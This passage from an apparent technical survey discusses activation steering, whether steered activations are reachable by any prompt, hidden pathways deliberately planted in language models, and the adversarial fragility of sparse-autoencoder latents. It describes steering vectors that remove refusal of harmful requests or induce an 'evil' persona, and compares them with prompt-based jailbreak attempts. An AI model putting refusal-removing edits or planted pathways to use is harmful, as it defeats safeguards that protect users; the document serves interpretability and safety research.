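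The same holds for a code with several active latents. If their decoder directions are linearly independent, at most one setting of their values decodes to any given natural activation, so all but countably many settings decode to activations that no prompt produces.

Counting alone can't rule out that a search ends on a natural activation, because an optimizer doesn't pick values at random. The SAE's reconstruction error, or dark matter, makes this much less likely. Suppose a code has 50 active latents, the activation has 2,048 entries, and the edit leaves out the reconstruction error. The code can decode exactly to a natural activation only if 50 latents can reconstruct that activation perfectly, and real SAEs leave an error on nearly every activation they encode.

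When a dictionary has more latents than the activation space has dimensions, its decoder directions normally span that space. A code with enough active latents, some of them perhaps negative, can then decode to any vector, including any natural activation. Whether an optimized code decodes to an activation that some prompt can produce therefore depends on the search's constraints and objective as well as on the dictionary.

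### Trying to recover a prompt from steered activations

Nikolaou and colleagues turned their theorem into an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a prompt from its activations at one layer. It tries tokens in the first position until the model produces the observed activation there, then keeps that token and moves to the second position. Each activation depends only on the current token and earlier ones, so a prompt of T tokens needs at most T × |V| trials, where |V| is the vocabulary size. On GPT-2 small, SIPIT recovered all 100 test prompts exactly.

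Mishra and colleagues ran SIPIT on steered activations from instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Gemma 3 1B. They used two steering vectors, one that removed the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests and one that gave it an "evil" persona, with ten prompts for each. Computing many candidates in one batch introduces small numerical differences, so they counted a match when one token's activation was about ten times closer to the target than the next best.

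The algorithm recovered the prompts from natural activations on all three models. On steered activations, it failed at the first token for every model and prompt. Only |V| activations can occur at the first position, one for each token in the vocabulary, and the algorithm checked them all, so no prompt reproduces the whole steered sequence. The test doesn't rule out that a steered activation occurs at a later position in an unrelated, longer prompt.

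The researchers then took the nearest token at each position, even though none matched. This nearly always recovered the original prompt, with occasional errors such as a wrong marker at the end. Given the recovered prompt, the model answered as it did without steering. Increasing the steering strength didn't make the activations match other tokens.

Mishra and colleagues conclude that steering causes shifts that no other prompt can imitate. Geometry provides a less striking explanation for part of this result. Let x be the original activation and x + δ the activation for a different token in the same place. The steered activation x + v is closer to the different token only if

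v · δ > ½‖δ‖²

In other words, the component of v along δ must be more than half as long as δ. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a vector unrelated to δ has only a small component along it, so it can be much longer than δ and still leave the original token nearest. The result shows that steering doesn't resemble swapping one word for another, as expected for a vector that represents refusal. It is weaker evidence about prompts with different earlier text.

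### Examples that change behaviour but not in the same way

A prompt with many examples of a model answering harmful requests can lead it to answer another one. Mishra and colleagues tested whether these longer prompts could reproduce steering. They placed between 1 and 64 examples, with answers generated under steering, before a test request, then compared the activations on the request and its steered answer with those from the steered run.

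In the Llama model, 32 to 64 examples often overcame refusal. But the activations were closest to the steered ones with no examples, and the distance grew as the researchers added more. In the other models, the distance also tended to grow, though only slightly. The paper infers that the examples and the steering vector produce similar behaviour by different means.

Total distance is an imprecise test of this claim. Suppose steering moves an activation by 5 along the refusal direction. A list of examples might move it by the same 5, and by another 10 in directions that represent the examples' topic and format. The distance from the steered activation would then rise from 5 to 10, even though both methods had the same effect on refusal. Measuring movement along the steering vector separately would show whether this happens.

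Other attempts also failed to reproduce the steered activations. An automatic prompt optimizer produced a prompt that requested the steered answer almost word for word, and the model still refused. In another test, the researchers put a steered answer in the prompt and told the Llama model to copy it. The model copied it exactly, but its activations differed from the steered ones.

### What exact unreachability leaves out

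The copying test also shows the limits of the theorem, which covers only activations. A model can produce the same text from different activations, so the theorem does not establish the claim, which Mishra and colleagues sometimes make, that no real prompt exhibits the steered behaviour. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches a proof that different prompts almost surely give different output probabilities as well, but probabilities that differ only in the tenth decimal place can still lead to the same words.

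The theorem also cannot separate harmless edits from harmful ones, since it applies equally to a steering vector multiplied by a billionth. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close steered activations come to natural ones. Methods that estimate the density of natural activations address that question more directly.

The paper is still right that steering a model into bad behaviour doesn't show that a prompt could do the same. In one of its tests, a simple prompt-based attack failed on all 572 harmful requests against a version of Llama 3 8B that had undergone latent adversarial training, while steering overcame the model's refusals on 91% of them. A stronger prompt might also have succeeded, so the comparison shows only that the two kinds of test can disagree.

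The gaps between natural activations come from the use of discrete tokens, and not from the layers that process them. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove this for inputs that can be any list of vectors, instead of only the embeddings of real tokens. Modern transformers normalize the input to each component and then add the component's output to the original input:

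g(x) = f(LN(x)) + x

The normalization LN keeps its output within a fixed size, so f can add only a limited amount. Reaching a target y requires an x that satisfies x = y − f(LN(x)). The right-hand side always stays within some large ball, and by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map from a ball to itself leaves at least one point in place, which is the required input.

Every layer can therefore produce any output, and so can a stack of layers. For any steered activations, some list of input vectors would produce them exactly, but those vectors almost certainly don't correspond to words. Jiang and Haghtalab acknowledge that their theorems don't directly apply to attacks that use ordinary prompts.

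Mishra and colleagues also tried adding between 1 and 15 freely optimized vectors before a prompt, but this failed to reproduce the steered responses. The result is consistent with the surjectivity theorem, which lets every input vector vary. It also shows that a failed search is weak evidence that no suitable input exists.

### Counting activations at 16-bit precision

The theorem assumes exact real numbers, but computers round them, even in ordinary 16-bit storage. Mishra and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't cover the effects of quantization, which stores numbers with fewer bits, though their inversion results did hold on a version of Llama with 4-bit weights.

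In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, changing a number by less than 1/512 of its value has no effect after rounding. If a steering vector changes every coordinate of an activation by less than that, the activation stays exactly the same, so the original prompt still produces it.

Long prompts create a larger problem. An activation with 2,048 entries of 16 bits each takes up 32,768 bits, so there are at most 2³²⁷⁶⁸ different activations. A token from a vocabulary of 128,256 carries about 17 bits. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, a study of how much text a single input vector can store, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) calculate that a vector of this size has room for roughly 1,931 tokens.

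By the same count, the injectivity theorem cannot hold exactly for prompts of 1,932 tokens, although neither they nor Mishra and colleagues draw this conclusion. There are about 45,000 times as many prompts of that length as possible activations, so some prompts must share a last-token activation at any given layer. Nikolaou and colleagues' search could easily have missed such collisions, since 100,000 texts are a negligible fraction of all possible prompts.

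This calculation shows that some prompts must produce the same activation, but not that every activation has a prompt that produces it. The prompts' activations could all lie in a small region of the space. So the proof no longer establishes whether some long prompt produces a given 16-bit activation, and neither does counting.

The conclusion is firmer for edits at every position. A prompt of n tokens carries about 17n bits, while its activations at one layer take up 32,768n bits. So even at finite precision, at most one in 2³²⁷⁵¹ⁿ of the possible activation sequences can come from a prompt, however the model works. This doesn't prove that any particular steered sequence is unreachable, but a match would be an extraordinary coincidence.

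### Matching the effect of a prompt with one steered token

An unreachable activation can still have the same effect on later computation as a prompt. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, derive when this happens in a single attention head. The head's output is a weighted average of the value vectors at earlier positions:

o = Σ_j a_j v_j / Σ_j a_j

Here a_j is the weight of token j before normalization and v_j is its value. Adding a token p to the end of the prompt adds a_p v_p to the top of the fraction and a_p to the bottom. Steering the existing last token t has exactly the same effect if its new weight and value are

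a′ = a_t + a_p

v′ = (a_t v_t + a_p v_p) / (a_t + a_p)

For example, if t has a weight of 1 and p a weight of 3, then to replace both tokens, the steered token needs a weight of 4 and a value three quarters of the way from v_t to v_p.

One steering vector r has to produce both changes. The head computes a token's value with one matrix, W_V, and the key that determines its attention weight with another, W_K. Zhu and Zhu's condition is that some direction z satisfies W_V z = 0 and q · W_K z ≠ 0, where q is the query of the later token that attends to the steered one. Moving along z changes the steered token's attention weight without changing its value, so one can choose r to get the value right and then add a multiple of z to correct the weight. The condition is usually easy to meet because W_V maps thousands of dimensions to far fewer and so sends many directions to zero.

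The r that produces a match for one query also works for other queries that differ from it only in directions perpendicular to two particular key vectors. For any other query, the error grows at most in proportion to the query's distance from this set of queries. More prompt tokens or more steered tokens can add constraints, which makes the match harder to maintain.

Zhu and Zhu tested these predictions on 100 examples with OLMo 3 7B, whose attention includes normalization and position information that the theory omits. They fitted a steering vector to imitate four prompt tokens, then changed the query. The error was very small when the query stayed within the predicted set and grew as the query moved away from it. Using more prompt tokens or steering more positions also tended to increase the error.

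An exact match for a whole layer is harder, because all its heads read the same steered activation. Zhu and Zhu construct an example with two heads where each head has a suitable vector but no single vector works for both. In other cases the heads' errors cancel when the layer combines their outputs. The theorem also assumes that all other activations stay fixed. In a real model, an edit at one layer changes the queries and keys at the next, so they don't claim to match a full run of the model.

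Their result is compatible with the proof that steered activations are unreachable. The steered activation still matches no prompt, but a later token reads from it exactly what it would have read from a longer prompt. Exact unreachability therefore doesn't imply an unnatural effect downstream. The construction doesn't guarantee a natural effect either, because if q · W_K z is close to zero, the edit may need a very large multiple of z, which will also affect other heads.

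Ordinary steering vectors only partly resemble the ones in this construction. The researchers calculated the vector that best imitates an added safety instruction across all the heads in a layer. At every depth they tested, its direction was broadly similar, but not identical, to that of the difference-of-means vector for safety.

They used difference-of-means vectors for their practical method, *prefix steering*, which steers only the last prompt token and perhaps the first few generated ones. They tested it on four Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models for safety, sentiment, politeness and two answer formats. Steering one or five tokens often retained much of the effect of steering every token, with less damage to accuracy on academic or mathematical questions.

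In one example, the researchers steered only the last token of a dangerous request, and the model wrote "Sorry" and continued with a refusal. The model may have kept refusing because later tokens attended to the steered one, or because the word "Sorry" was enough. The experiments don't distinguish these explanations, but giving the unedited model the request followed by "Sorry" would help. If it also continued with a refusal, then ordinary activations that a prompt can produce would be enough to explain everything after the first word.

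## Hidden pathways planted in language models

Steered activations almost never match those any prompt produces, but that alone doesn't invalidate an experiment. How later layers process them matters more. Grant and colleagues call divergence from natural activations harmless when it doesn't affect later computation and pernicious when it triggers a hidden pathway.

### How far common edits diverge

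The disc example showed that combining coordinates from two natural activations can produce an activation outside the natural region. To test whether edits leave the natural region in practice, Grant and colleagues compared sets of edited and natural activations using the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance the points of one set must move to turn it into the other. They tested three methods in Llama-based models: adding a difference of means, replacing activations with SAE reconstructions, and editing a learned subspace. In each case, the edited set was further from the natural activations than a second natural set was. The SAE test used 2,000 reconstructions from one layer of Llama 3 8B, with no changes to the codes. Grant and colleagues don't conclude that the methods are invalid, since the distance includes harmless divergence.

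The same edit can be pernicious on one input but not on another. In the toy circuit from the first section, adding the difference between the class averages flipped the class B input (0, 0, 1, 0) to A through the hidden pathway, unit 3. Adding it to the other class B input, (0, 0, 1, 1), also flips the decision, but through unit 1, which fires on a natural class A input. Neither edited vector is itself natural. A steering vector that works through an ordinary pathway on one prompt may use a hidden pathway on another.

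A hidden pathway can also go unnoticed until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the circuit with a third class, C, whose score depends on unit 3 and on a value supplied by the context. When the edit switches on unit 3, the circuit outputs C once the context value exceeds 0.75. On natural inputs, the value would have to exceed 1.25. A researcher who tests only context values below 0.75 would see the intended class A every time.

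### A dispute over misleading directions

Researchers were already arguing about hidden pathways in connection with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find a direction that carries a concept. It needs pairs of prompts that differ only in that concept, such as a singular and a plural subject. For a direction v of length 1, the edit copies the component along v from the activation x_s of one prompt into the activation x_t of the other:

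x′ = x_t + (v · x_s − v · x_t)v

Training adjusts v until the model gives the first prompt's answer. According to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, researchers then take success as sufficient evidence that the network implements the algorithm they have in mind. But the edited activation takes its value along v from one natural activation and everything perpendicular to v from another, and these two parts may never occur together naturally. The edit therefore always passes a check that each part is within its natural range, even when it would fail a check of the two parts together.

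Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how this can mislead. They add a disconnected direction, which varies with the concept but doesn't affect later layers, to a dormant one, which affects later layers but stays constant on natural inputs. Copying the component along their sum turns variation in the disconnected direction into a change in the dormant one.

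Their toy network turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals x. Suppose we copy the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes 5, as if the network stored its input along that direction. But the third value, which normally carries the signal, is still 1, and the output changed only because the edit raised the second value, which is 0 on every natural input.

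They found a similar case in GPT-2 small, using sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just before naming the person John gives something to. The model should answer "Mary", and its computation depends on which name came first. They used DAS to search the neuron activations of the feed-forward (MLP) layer in block 8 for a direction encoding this order. Earlier work had found that layer unimportant for the task. The layer has 3,072 neurons and only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on its output.

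The direction Makelov and colleagues found reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the layer's output, the reduction was only 13.5%. Copying the activity of every neuron in the layer increased the preference by 8%. In the residual stream, a learned direction reduced the preference by 140.7%, reversing it on average, and copying the whole activation reduced it by 123.6%. They therefore recommend searching in the residual stream and checking any result with other methods.

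In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the term "illusion". They argue that natural activations usually vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a faithful direction can overlap with those too. They also note that the direction in GPT-2's MLP layer changed the model's answer on only 4.2% of prompts, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure. In another experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so each direction might simply produce that answer.

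Wu and colleagues also apply the test, which removes the ignored part of a direction, to the toy network's third value, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Only 20% of the effect remains, so the test would reject a correct answer. That figure comes from leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length, and rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' code does, restores the whole effect. But the misleading direction also keeps its whole effect with rescaling, and without it keeps 40%, more than the correct direction. The test therefore cannot identify the misleading direction in the toy network with or without rescaling.

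The comparison with the whole MLP layer is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on how one splits the direction. Even so, the layer might contain two meaningful signals that normally cancel out, and copying one direction would reveal only one of them. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely, partly because they also found effective directions after replacing the layer's weights with random ones. Neither side could settle the question because nobody knew for certain which computation the model used.

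### Building a pathway and switching it off

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) avoids this problem by adding hidden pathways to real language models, namely GPT-2 small, Pythia 1.4B, Pythia 6.9B and Qwen2.5 7B. In the gender task, the model continues "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". In the agreement task, it continues "The keys near the cabinet" with "are" or "is". The edits change the residual stream at the subject or at the last token, and the planted pathway is in a later layer.

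A planted unit computes

a = ReLU(u · x − b)

where x is the normalized input to that layer's MLP at the last token and u is a direction of length 1. The threshold b is slightly higher than the largest value of u · x on any of the benchmark prompts. The unit is therefore silent on all of them, and the model's answers stay the same. If an edit pushes u · x above b, the unit fires and can change the answer. An overshoot of one standard deviation shifts the log odds between the two answers by about 3.

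Each modified model has 24 such units. Half respond to directions in which natural activations vary a lot, so an edit can trigger them by moving an activation too far along one of these directions. The other half respond to directions in which natural activations barely vary.

There are four families of pathway, which differ in where the units send their output:

- **Silent:** the units write straight to the residual stream.
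- **Hijack:** they drive one existing neuron.
- **Distributed:** they drive 64 existing neurons.
- **In-range:** they drive 128 existing neurons, but each stays within its natural range, so only the combination is unnatural.

In-range pathways resemble the code (10, 10) in the two-latent example, where each value occurred on real data but the two never occurred together. In the other three families, at least one neuron can behave in a way it never does on the benchmark prompts.

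Liu and Chen labeled each edit by running it with the planted pathways on and again with them off. An edit is a wrong-mechanism success if it produces the intended answer but the answer flips when the pathways are off. They tested about 1.4 million edits.

The labels are exact for the planted pathways, but "natural" here refers to a set of templated sentences, so a unit that fires on none of them might still fire on other text. Liu and Chen acknowledge that a separate set of natural text would be a stricter reference.

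### Distance at the edited site

If distance from natural activations revealed hidden pathways, wrong-mechanism successes should lie further away than genuine ones. Liu and Chen score this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success receives a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These are the results for the gender task, where the clamping tests are methods they designed themselves:

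| Model | Distance to nearest natural activation, all families | Range clamping, first three families | Range clamping, in-range | Projection before clamping, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.35–0.46 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.25–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.35–0.44 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.21–0.32 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

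Distance scored below chance in every model (0.21 to 0.46), so wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Distance from a flat surface fitted to nearby natural activations gave almost the same scores. On the agreement task, scores for nearest-neighbour distance ranged from 0.20 to 0.62.

Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can tip the answer when a planted unit helps, while a genuine success often needs a larger change. This pattern appears only when failed edits are excluded. When they were included, the same measure of distance from natural activations scored between 0.53 and 0.80 on the gender task at identifying edits dominated by the planted pathways. Large edits are more likely to trigger a pathway, but also more likely to succeed without one. Keeping only the successful edits closest to natural activations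 would have discarded more genuine successes than false ones.

### Clamping the later neurons

The clamping test, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), examines what happens after the edit. For each later MLP neuron, it records the range of values at the last token on natural prompts that lead to the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end. It then repeats the edited run while forcing every neuron to stay within its range. The score is

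HPC = max(0, m − m_c) / m_typical

where m is the margin by which the edited model favours its answer, in log odds, m_c is that answer's margin after clamping, and m_typical is the median margin on natural prompts. If clamping reduces the margin from 6 to 1 and a typical margin is 4, the score is 1.25. The activity outside the natural ranges then supplied more than a whole typical margin. An edit that later layers ignore scores zero. The test doesn't need to know which pathways exist.

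Clamping scored between 0.82 and 1.00 on the silent, hijack and distributed families across both tasks. The silent family is an easy case because a planted unit's natural range is zero, so clamping switches it off, much as the labelling does. The other two are more informative because clamping still lets existing neurons vary within their natural ranges.

The test does much worse on in-range pathways because it only checks whether activity is within range. To detect unnatural combinations, Liu and Chen first projected each layer's neuron activity onto a flat surface fitted to its 30 nearest natural neighbours with the same answer. This raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 on both Pythia models and on Qwen's agreement task, but the scores stayed close to chance on the gender task for GPT-2 and Qwen.

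Individual scores are also less stable than the averages. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 experiment on a different graphics processor, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66 and the clamping score fell from 0.86 to 0.76. The main pattern held across three random seeds on each of the larger models.

### Optimization takes the planted route

The clearest evidence about optimized edits comes from training DAS on models that already contain planted pathways. On the gender task, 81 to 100% of its successes depended mainly on the planted pathways in the silent, hijack and distributed families, meaning that the pathways supplied more than half of the margin. The table shows these shares for each model:

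| Model | Gender, first three families | Gender, in-range | Agreement, first three families | Agreement, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 17% | 0.2–7% | 7% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 81–91% | 16% | 17–26% | 18% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 86–97% | 6% | 46–47% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95–100% | 25% | 47–76% | 38% |

DAS rewards any direction that produces the intended answer, whatever computation leads to it. On the agreement task, where Liu and Chen describe the natural signal as strong, GPT-2 rarely used the planted route. The shares therefore depend on how easy the planted route is compared with the natural one. Because the researchers deliberately made their pathways powerful, the figures don't estimate how often optimization finds hidden pathways in ordinary models.

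An edit can also trigger a pathway that was absent when the edit was optimized. The researchers took directions that DAS had learned on the unmodified models and applied them to the modified ones at up to four times the normal strength. On the gender task, 31 to 77% of the resulting successes in the first three families depended mainly on the planted pathways. Steering also commonly overshoots normal strength, as in Templeton and colleagues' clamping experiments.

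A further test, *restricted DAS*, excluded from the search the direction found in the unmodified model and the 32 directions in which activations at the edited site vary most. If those directions contain the whole natural signal, any success must come from other directions. Restricted DAS still succeeded on 8 to 26% of the gender edits with the first three families, and the planted pathways dominated 76 to 100% of those successes. On the agreement task, they dominated only 20 to 51% of successes in the Pythia models, probably because the natural signal extends beyond the excluded directions.

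### Penalizing unnatural activity downstream

Grant and colleagues had already tried to make DAS safer by adding a penalty that pulls each edited activation toward the average of natural activations with the intended meaning. At low strengths, the penalty reduced overall divergence without reducing accuracy in a 7-billion-parameter model. But the penalty acts at the edited site, as do diffusion models that pull steered activations back toward natural ones, and distance at that site was a poor guide to the planted pathways.

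Liu and Chen instead penalize unnatural activity in the later layers. For each later MLP layer, they fit a subspace to the neuron activity on natural prompts with the intended answer. They then add a term to the DAS loss that measures the relative distance of the layer's activity from this subspace. They tested the penalty only on GPT-2.

On the gender task, the penalty reduced the share of successes dominated by planted pathways from 98.5–100% to 4.5–4.7% in the first three families. The success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. DAS could therefore produce the intended answer through the model's own computation, but without the penalty it almost always used the planted pathways.

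The penalty failed when the search could not use the natural signal, because it can only favour a natural route over a hidden one if the search can reach the natural route. With restricted DAS, the penalty reduced the success rate from 66% to 17% for hijack pathways, but only from 52.5% to 41% for silent ones and from 34.5% to 30% for distributed ones. Planted pathways still dominated 92 to 100% of the remaining successes.

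The penalty's effect on in-range pathways is largely unknown. In these experiments, unrestricted DAS did not rely on those pathways even without the penalty, so the penalty had almost nothing to correct.

### The same tests on unmodified models

Liu and Chen also applied their clamping test to the original models to see whether ordinary edits already rely on hidden pathways. They counted the successful edits that scored above 1, which means out-of-range neuron activity supplied more than a typical margin. Besides the gender and agreement tasks, they tested GPT-2, Pythia 6.9B and Qwen on choosing between two names.

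The share was at most 0.8% in every model and task for standard edits, which included copying whole activations, adding differences of means, and DAS with and without random changes to its direction. Most combinations of model, task and method had no such cases, and Qwen had none. The Qwen result on the gender task is based on relatively few examples, since edits to its subject token rarely changed the answer.

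Restricted DAS usually gave the same result. In Pythia 6.9B, the researchers excluded the main DAS direction and the single direction of greatest variation. The search still succeeded on 24 to 33% of examples, depending on the task, but none of the 2,232 successes had a score above 1. This supports one of Wu and colleagues' arguments against treating unexpected successes as illusions, which is that a direction outside the expected subspace can succeed because the natural signal extends beyond it.

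Qwen2.5 7B was the exception. With the same exclusions, 49 of 154 successes on the agreement task and 10 of 71 on the gender task scored above 1, some as high as about 6. All of these came from edits at the last token. The neurons involved are active on natural prompts, but the edits pushed them beyond their usual range. The edited activations were also 2.5 to 7 times further from the surface fitted to nearby natural activations than copied activations at the same place were.

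Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because there is no planted pathway they could switch off to confirm the explanation. Clamping can also exaggerate a score if later layers respond to the clamped neurons in unexpected ways. Still, these are the edits that most need further investigation before anyone uses their success as evidence about Qwen.

To test how informative the low rates elsewhere are, the researchers applied the same threshold to wrong-mechanism successes in the modified models. It caught 80 to 94% of those that used silent, hijack or distributed pathways, but at most 2.6% of those that used in-range ones. The unmodified models' results are therefore good evidence that standard edits on these tasks rarely depend on out-of-range neurons, but almost no evidence about unnatural combinations of neurons that each stay within range.

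The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, and only every second layer in the two largest models. It could miss a pathway through attention or at another token.

### Effects that run through attention

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) looked for suspicious effects with a method that includes attention. They compared each learned edit with copying the whole activation at the same place. Copying needs no training, so it shows how much of the difference between two prompts the network itself carries through that place.

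Copying one component of the difference between two activations can change the output more than copying the whole difference. Suppose two activations differ by (1, 0) and the output is the sum of the two coordinates. Copying the whole difference raises the output by 1. Copying only the component along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1) raises it by about 1.21, because this also changes the second coordinate, which is the same in both activations. If the output depends only on the second coordinate, copying the whole difference has no effect, but copying the component along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1) raises the output by 0.5. This second case is Makelov and colleagues' combination of a disconnected direction (the first coordinate) and a dormant one (the second).

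The researchers tested DAS throughout six unmodified models with up to about a billion parameters. At 4,630 combinations of layer and sentence position, copying the whole activation had no detectable effect on the answer, even when they also copied one other part of the sentence. But DAS had a significant effect at 4,300 of them. Freezing the attention weights at their unedited values removed 75% of the total effect at those places.

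Most of these effects were small, with a median of only 4% of the effect of switching the whole prompt, so few would change an answer by themselves. Still, DAS can produce effects at places where the natural difference between prompts has none, often through a part of the model that Liu and Chen's clamping test doesn't examine. These effects don't prove that the later layers use a distinct hidden pathway.

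The training objective explains much of the excess. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the effect of the full copy instead of making the answer as likely as possible, its effects came close to the full copy's. They recommend reporting the full copy's effect beside every learned one and repeating the edit with attention frozen.

The comparison measures the size of an effect and doesn't establish which mechanism produced it. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues considered faithful also had a larger effect than the full copy, 140.7% compared with 123.6%.

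### From learned directions to SAE codes

None of these optimizers searched over SAE codes. DAS optimizes a direction in activation space, without a dictionary, a sparsity penalty or limits on individual latents. The 81 to 100% figure is therefore not an estimate for optimized codes.

The later layers, however, receive only the edited activation, so if an optimized code and a DAS edit produce the same activation, they trigger the same planted units. Searches over codes can also reward a correct answer however the model reaches it, as when Farhang and colleagues tuned 20 latents for accuracy.

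How easily an optimizer reaches hidden pathways may depend on its search space. Farhang and colleagues' edits combined only 20 decoder directions with small weights, which leaves an optimizer fewer directions to choose from than DAS has. But a search that can change thousands of latents by any amount can reach almost any direction. It can also move much further along that direction than DAS, which copies an existing value unless the researcher deliberately scales it up.

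An incomplete dictionary could create a problem similar to restricted DAS. If the feature the model normally uses is in the SAE's dark matter, a search over latents may be unable to change it. Any success would then have to come through another pathway, and a downstream penalty might not help.

The clamping test works unchanged on an optimized code, provided the task has two possible answers and natural prompts for each. Liu and Chen's penalty is differentiable, so a researcher could also add it to a gradient search over latent values. A direct test would be to plant the same units in GPT-2 small, which has public SAEs, optimize latent values to change "he" to "she", and then switch the units off.

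## Text written to switch latents on or off

Researchers can search for text that makes the encoder give a latent the value they want, instead of setting the latent by hand. The unedited model computes the resulting activation, so it is natural by definition. The latent's meaning is still in doubt, because a text might switch the latent on without containing the concept in its label, or contain that concept and leave the latent off.

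### Changing one token

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much a single token can alter an SAE's code. They used SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, and texts of about 5 to 30 tokens, including news headlines and film reviews. They appended "The previous sentence is about" to each text and encoded the activation at the last token, where they expected the text's meaning to be represented.

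They then replaced one token of the text, or added one at the end. In the untargeted setting, the aim was to make the new code as different as possible from the original. In the targeted setting, the aim was to make it resemble the code of an unrelated text. Each setting had a population-level version, which concerned the strongest latents as a group, and a single-latent version, which concerned whether one chosen latent was on or off. The population-level measure was

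overlap = |A ∩ B| / k

where A and B are the sets of the k most active latents for two texts.

In Gemma 2 9B, one token cut the overlap with the original text to roughly 20 to 30%. In the targeted setting, one token nearly doubled the overlap with the unrelated text, which had started below 30%. These figures are averages over every position in the text, so they don't depend on finding one vulnerable word. The researchers could also switch more than 60% of the single latents they chose, and about 90% when turning a latent off. They consistently failed only when they tried to turn on the latents that were least active on the original text. Many of these are probably dead, meaning no input activates them.

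Harmless edits also reduce the overlap. When a language model replaced one word with a synonym, the overlap fell to between 66 and 73%, although none of the chosen single latents switched on or off. The measure counts a barely active latent as much as a dominant one, so part of this drop may come from weak latents crossing the threshold. Even so, the best overlap with an unrelated text was only about 15 percentage points lower, so a business headline with one strange token can share almost as many latents with a sports headline as a text shares with its reworded copy.

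The model's activations seemed to change less. Li and colleagues trained linear classifiers to detect one broad fact about each text from its activation, such as whether a headline was about business. After the token changed, the share of texts where the classifiers missed this fact rose by 0 to 4.5 percentage points. The model's summaries also rarely mentioned the new token. Li and colleagues conclude that the SAE is fragile even where the model is stable.

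The comparison is somewhat unfair to the SAE. The classifier tests for one fact that the rest of the text still supports, while the overlap covers many latents, some of which should change when a stray token appears in a short headline. Training the same classifiers on the SAE codes would be a better test. But anyone who judged these texts by their strongest latents would have misread many of them, even though the model still represented their subject.

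### Latents that respond to wording

A latent's label can also be wrong from the start. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, examined latents that appear to represent reasoning. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they picked the 100 latents that best separated worked-out reasoning from ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of the tokens that most activated each latent into the ordinary text. Between 45 and 90% of the latents responded, though some only weakly. In the main experiments, the effect was large for 23 to 66% of the latents.

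The researchers then had Gemini 3 Pro look for counterexamples to 248 of the latents that had not responded. For every one, it wrote text that activated the latent but contained no reasoning, and paraphrased reasoning so that the latent stayed almost off. This test is very strict, because a latent that was right 95% of the time on ordinary text could still fail it. The model may also represent reasoning across many latents. The results do show that the activation of any one of these latents doesn't prove that reasoning is present.

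Sparsity is one explanation for why latents can respond to cue words rather than reasoning. Suppose every reasoning text contains a cue, such as the word "wait", that adds 1 to the activation along one direction. The rest of the reasoning adds a vector of the same length, spread over 100 other directions with 0.1 along each. All these directions are perpendicular, and the SAE has a perfect dictionary, with one latent for each. With a sparsity penalty of λ = 0.4, the best code reduces each value by 0.2 and sets anything smaller than 0.2 to zero. The cue's latent is then 0.8 and the other 100 are zero, so the code represents only the cue. Ma, Liang and colleagues prove a general version of this result for an idealized encoder, in which the surviving part of the reasoning shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows.

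The opposite failure, in which the concept is present but the latent is off, seems less common. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model examples of text that activated a latent and asked it for ten similar ones. Of 1,347 latents in Gemma 2 2B that scored well on interpretability, 82 fired on half or less of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or less. Human raters found 79% of the texts that failed to activate their latent indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it, so poor imitations don't explain the failures. The study left out rare latents and those that depend on long context, which may be less reliable.

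In steering, then, setting a latent to its intended value doesn't guarantee that the concept is present. Someone who sets a "reasoning" latent to its usual value may only be adding whatever the model represents when it reads "wait". The experiment would then be about the wrong concept, even if the decoded activation were entirely typical.

### Searching for the strongest text

Researchers also use text search to find out what a latent responds to. The usual method is to run a model on a large dataset and collect the texts that activate the latent most, but the dataset may not contain the best examples. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) constructs the text instead. It starts from single tokens and adds others to which the model assigns high probability, keeping the versions that activate the latent most. It then improves several groups of ten-token texts by swapping tokens, choosing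 some swaps with gradients and the rest with the model's predictions. Keeping the groups separate stops the search from settling too early on variations of one text.

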